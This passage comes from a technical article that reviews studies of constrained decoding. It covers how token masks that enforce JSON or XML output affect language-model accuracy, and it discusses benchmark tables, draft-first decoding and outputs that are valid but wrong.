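where $\alpha^*_t$ is the probability of the legal tokens at step $t$ of the correct answer. None of these factors can exceed 1, so dividing by them cannot make the correct answer less likely. If the mask removes any probability along the way, the correct answer becomes more likely. The conclusion also holds if the program always takes the most probable token. When every token of the correct answer is already the model's first choice, removing illegal competitors leaves it there.

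Reddy and colleagues use the same equation to explain why masking does harm. Their explanation and the theorem can both be right because the theorem compares masking with no masking, while they compare it with the ideal. If the output starting with b is the correct answer in the earlier example, masking raises its chance from 36% to 40%, as the theorem requires, but the ideal would be 86%.

The assumption about reasoning fails when the model has to reason inside the JSON, because the mask then affects the reasoning too. In an extreme case reported by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points under a mask for XML, another structured format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Requesting XML without the mask lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Lee and colleagues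 suspect that OpenAI trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON.

The rule can also exclude the correct answer, or at least the most natural way to express it. Nguyen and colleagues had models classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" and then used a mask that allowed only synonyms such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

They used eleven open models, ten to solve the problems and one only to extract answers from other models' text. They compared outputs with and without a mask, under the same prompts, on the last-letter task and a longer version with eight names. A mask that enforced only the format did not lower average accuracy in any of 40 comparisons. The table shows some of the results for four names. In the last column, the mask also required the answer to be exactly four letters.

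| Model and place of the reasoning | No mask | Format mask | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before the JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, inside the JSON | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, inside the JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, before the JSON | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

On the longer version of the task, none of the JSON that Gemma produced without token masking passed the parser, probably because the parser rejected even correct JSON if it was wrapped in a Markdown code block. Many developers would remove the wrapping.

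Llama's gain of 17.4 points came entirely from the four-letter rule. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". The mask prevented it from stopping after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". This correction is useful, and developers often know facts such as the answer's length in advance, but it makes the final answer match the reasoning without improving the reasoning.

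### Draft-first decoding

Reddy and colleagues first let the model write a draft without a mask, then have it produce the JSON under the mask in a second pass, with the draft in its context. Drafting lets the model reason freely and makes the legal tokens more probable, so the mask changes less. On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, this raised the share of outputs that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.4% to 95.2% for Qwen2.5 14B.

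In one of their examples, the model had to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ for $x$. When a mask allowed only an answer field, the model wrote 27, which is the value of $2x-1$. When it wrote a draft first, it correctly answered 14. But a model might make the same mistake without a mask if it were told to answer without showing its working. The schema for GSM8K did include a field for the steps, so a lack of space for reasoning cannot explain the results there.

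Reddy and colleagues used MATH500, a set of competition problems, to test whether the prompt or the mask causes the damage. The table combines figures from that test with their main results.

| Model | Plain prompt, right in any form | JSON prompt, right in any form | JSON prompt, right and valid | JSON prompt and mask | Draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
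| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

When only answers in valid JSON counted, adding the mask to the JSON prompt barely changed the 14B model's score, which went from 47.0% to 47.6%. Reddy and colleagues blame the mask for a drop from 70.8% to 47.6%, but the 70.8% apparently includes right answers in invalid JSON, while the masked scores are identical to those in their main results, which required valid output. On GSM8K, with valid JSON required, the mask improved the scores of five of the six models, but the 14B model fell from 91.1% to 86.4%.

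These results are therefore compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem for software that can read only valid JSON, but the mask made results much worse for a person who could read an answer in any form. More than 90% of masked outputs were valid, so the validity requirement can explain only a small part of the gap between 70.8% and 47.6%.

This harm does conflict with Lee and colleagues' results. Their closest comparison to Reddy and colleagues' test used JSON on the same problems, and the mask lowered their six models' scores by about 4 points on average and 11 at most. In Reddy and colleagues' test, it lowered scores by between 9 and 28 points. The models and schemas differed, and the marking may have too. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge because a program kept missing right answers inside the markup.

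Single backslashes may also have spoiled some answers. Mathematical notation uses many backslashes, and JSON requires each one to be doubled. A mask accepts `\frac` with a single backslash because `\f` is a legal JSON code for a page break, but the software then reads a page break followed by "rac". This is only a guess, but it would help to explain why the second pass lost between 16% and 27% of the drafts' right answers, a lot for a task that is mostly copying.

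The studies also tested narrow rules against different baselines, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Reddy and colleagues compared a mask requiring a whole number in the answer field with a looser one that allowed text, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on GSM8K fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. They report a larger drop for the 3B model, from 81.6% to 63.0%, but 81.6% is the 7B model's score in their main results. Starting from the 3B model's score of 73.2%, the drop would be about 10 points. Nguyen and colleagues also required whole numbers on GSM8K but compared the mask with no mask, and every model improved.

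Researchers agree much more about the remedy. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average when the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second request than when it wrote the structured answer directly. Draft-first decoding also beat ordinary masking when both used the same total number of tokens, though by only 3 to 9 points. It took 13% longer than masking on the 7B model and 36% longer on the 1B model. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method with less overhead, which switches the mask on only after the model has finished reasoning and adds fewer than 15 tokens.

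Models with a separate reasoning stage can work in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such reasoning removed most of the loss. But Reddy and colleagues found that a small reasoning model's score on MATH500 fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when the mask covered only the answer. The theorem rules out such a loss if the masked and unmasked runs have the same prompt, reasoning and grading, so at least one of these must have differed.

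### Valid output with the wrong content

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid JSON, with or without a mask, but 91.5% of the entries were correct without the mask and only 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 masked failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, one request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the masked output set the duration to 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

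The mask alone probably did not cause the failure. The unmasked outputs were already valid, so with the same prompt, a mask that allowed them would have removed almost nothing. The masking software may have enforced a different field order or spacing, or the prompts may have differed. The prompt printed in the paper does not list the six required fields, and no model would guess a name like `duration_minutes` every time, so the unmasked runs presumably had fuller instructions. Even so, this failure could easily happen in a product, and checking the JSON would not reveal it.

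Ray also gave three small models 1,000 simple problems each. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that was both valid and correct went from 12.0% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Software that checks validity could have caught and retried more than a third of the outputs produced without the mask, but it would have accepted every wrong answer produced with it. The effect varied by model, and SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate with the mask.

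Masking can fix some errors of content as well as errors of form. In Chavan's tests, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the mask eliminated this error. Another task called for both a web search and an email, but the schema required only at least one action, so the mask did not prevent Qwen3 0.6B from requesting just the search, as it also did without the mask. Llama 3.2 1B requested both under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

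A stricter schema could have required both actions, but no schema can ensure that an email's content is useful. Ray recommends that developers track how often valid output is wrong. They need test cases with known answers to do this, even though the mask itself needs no labelled data.
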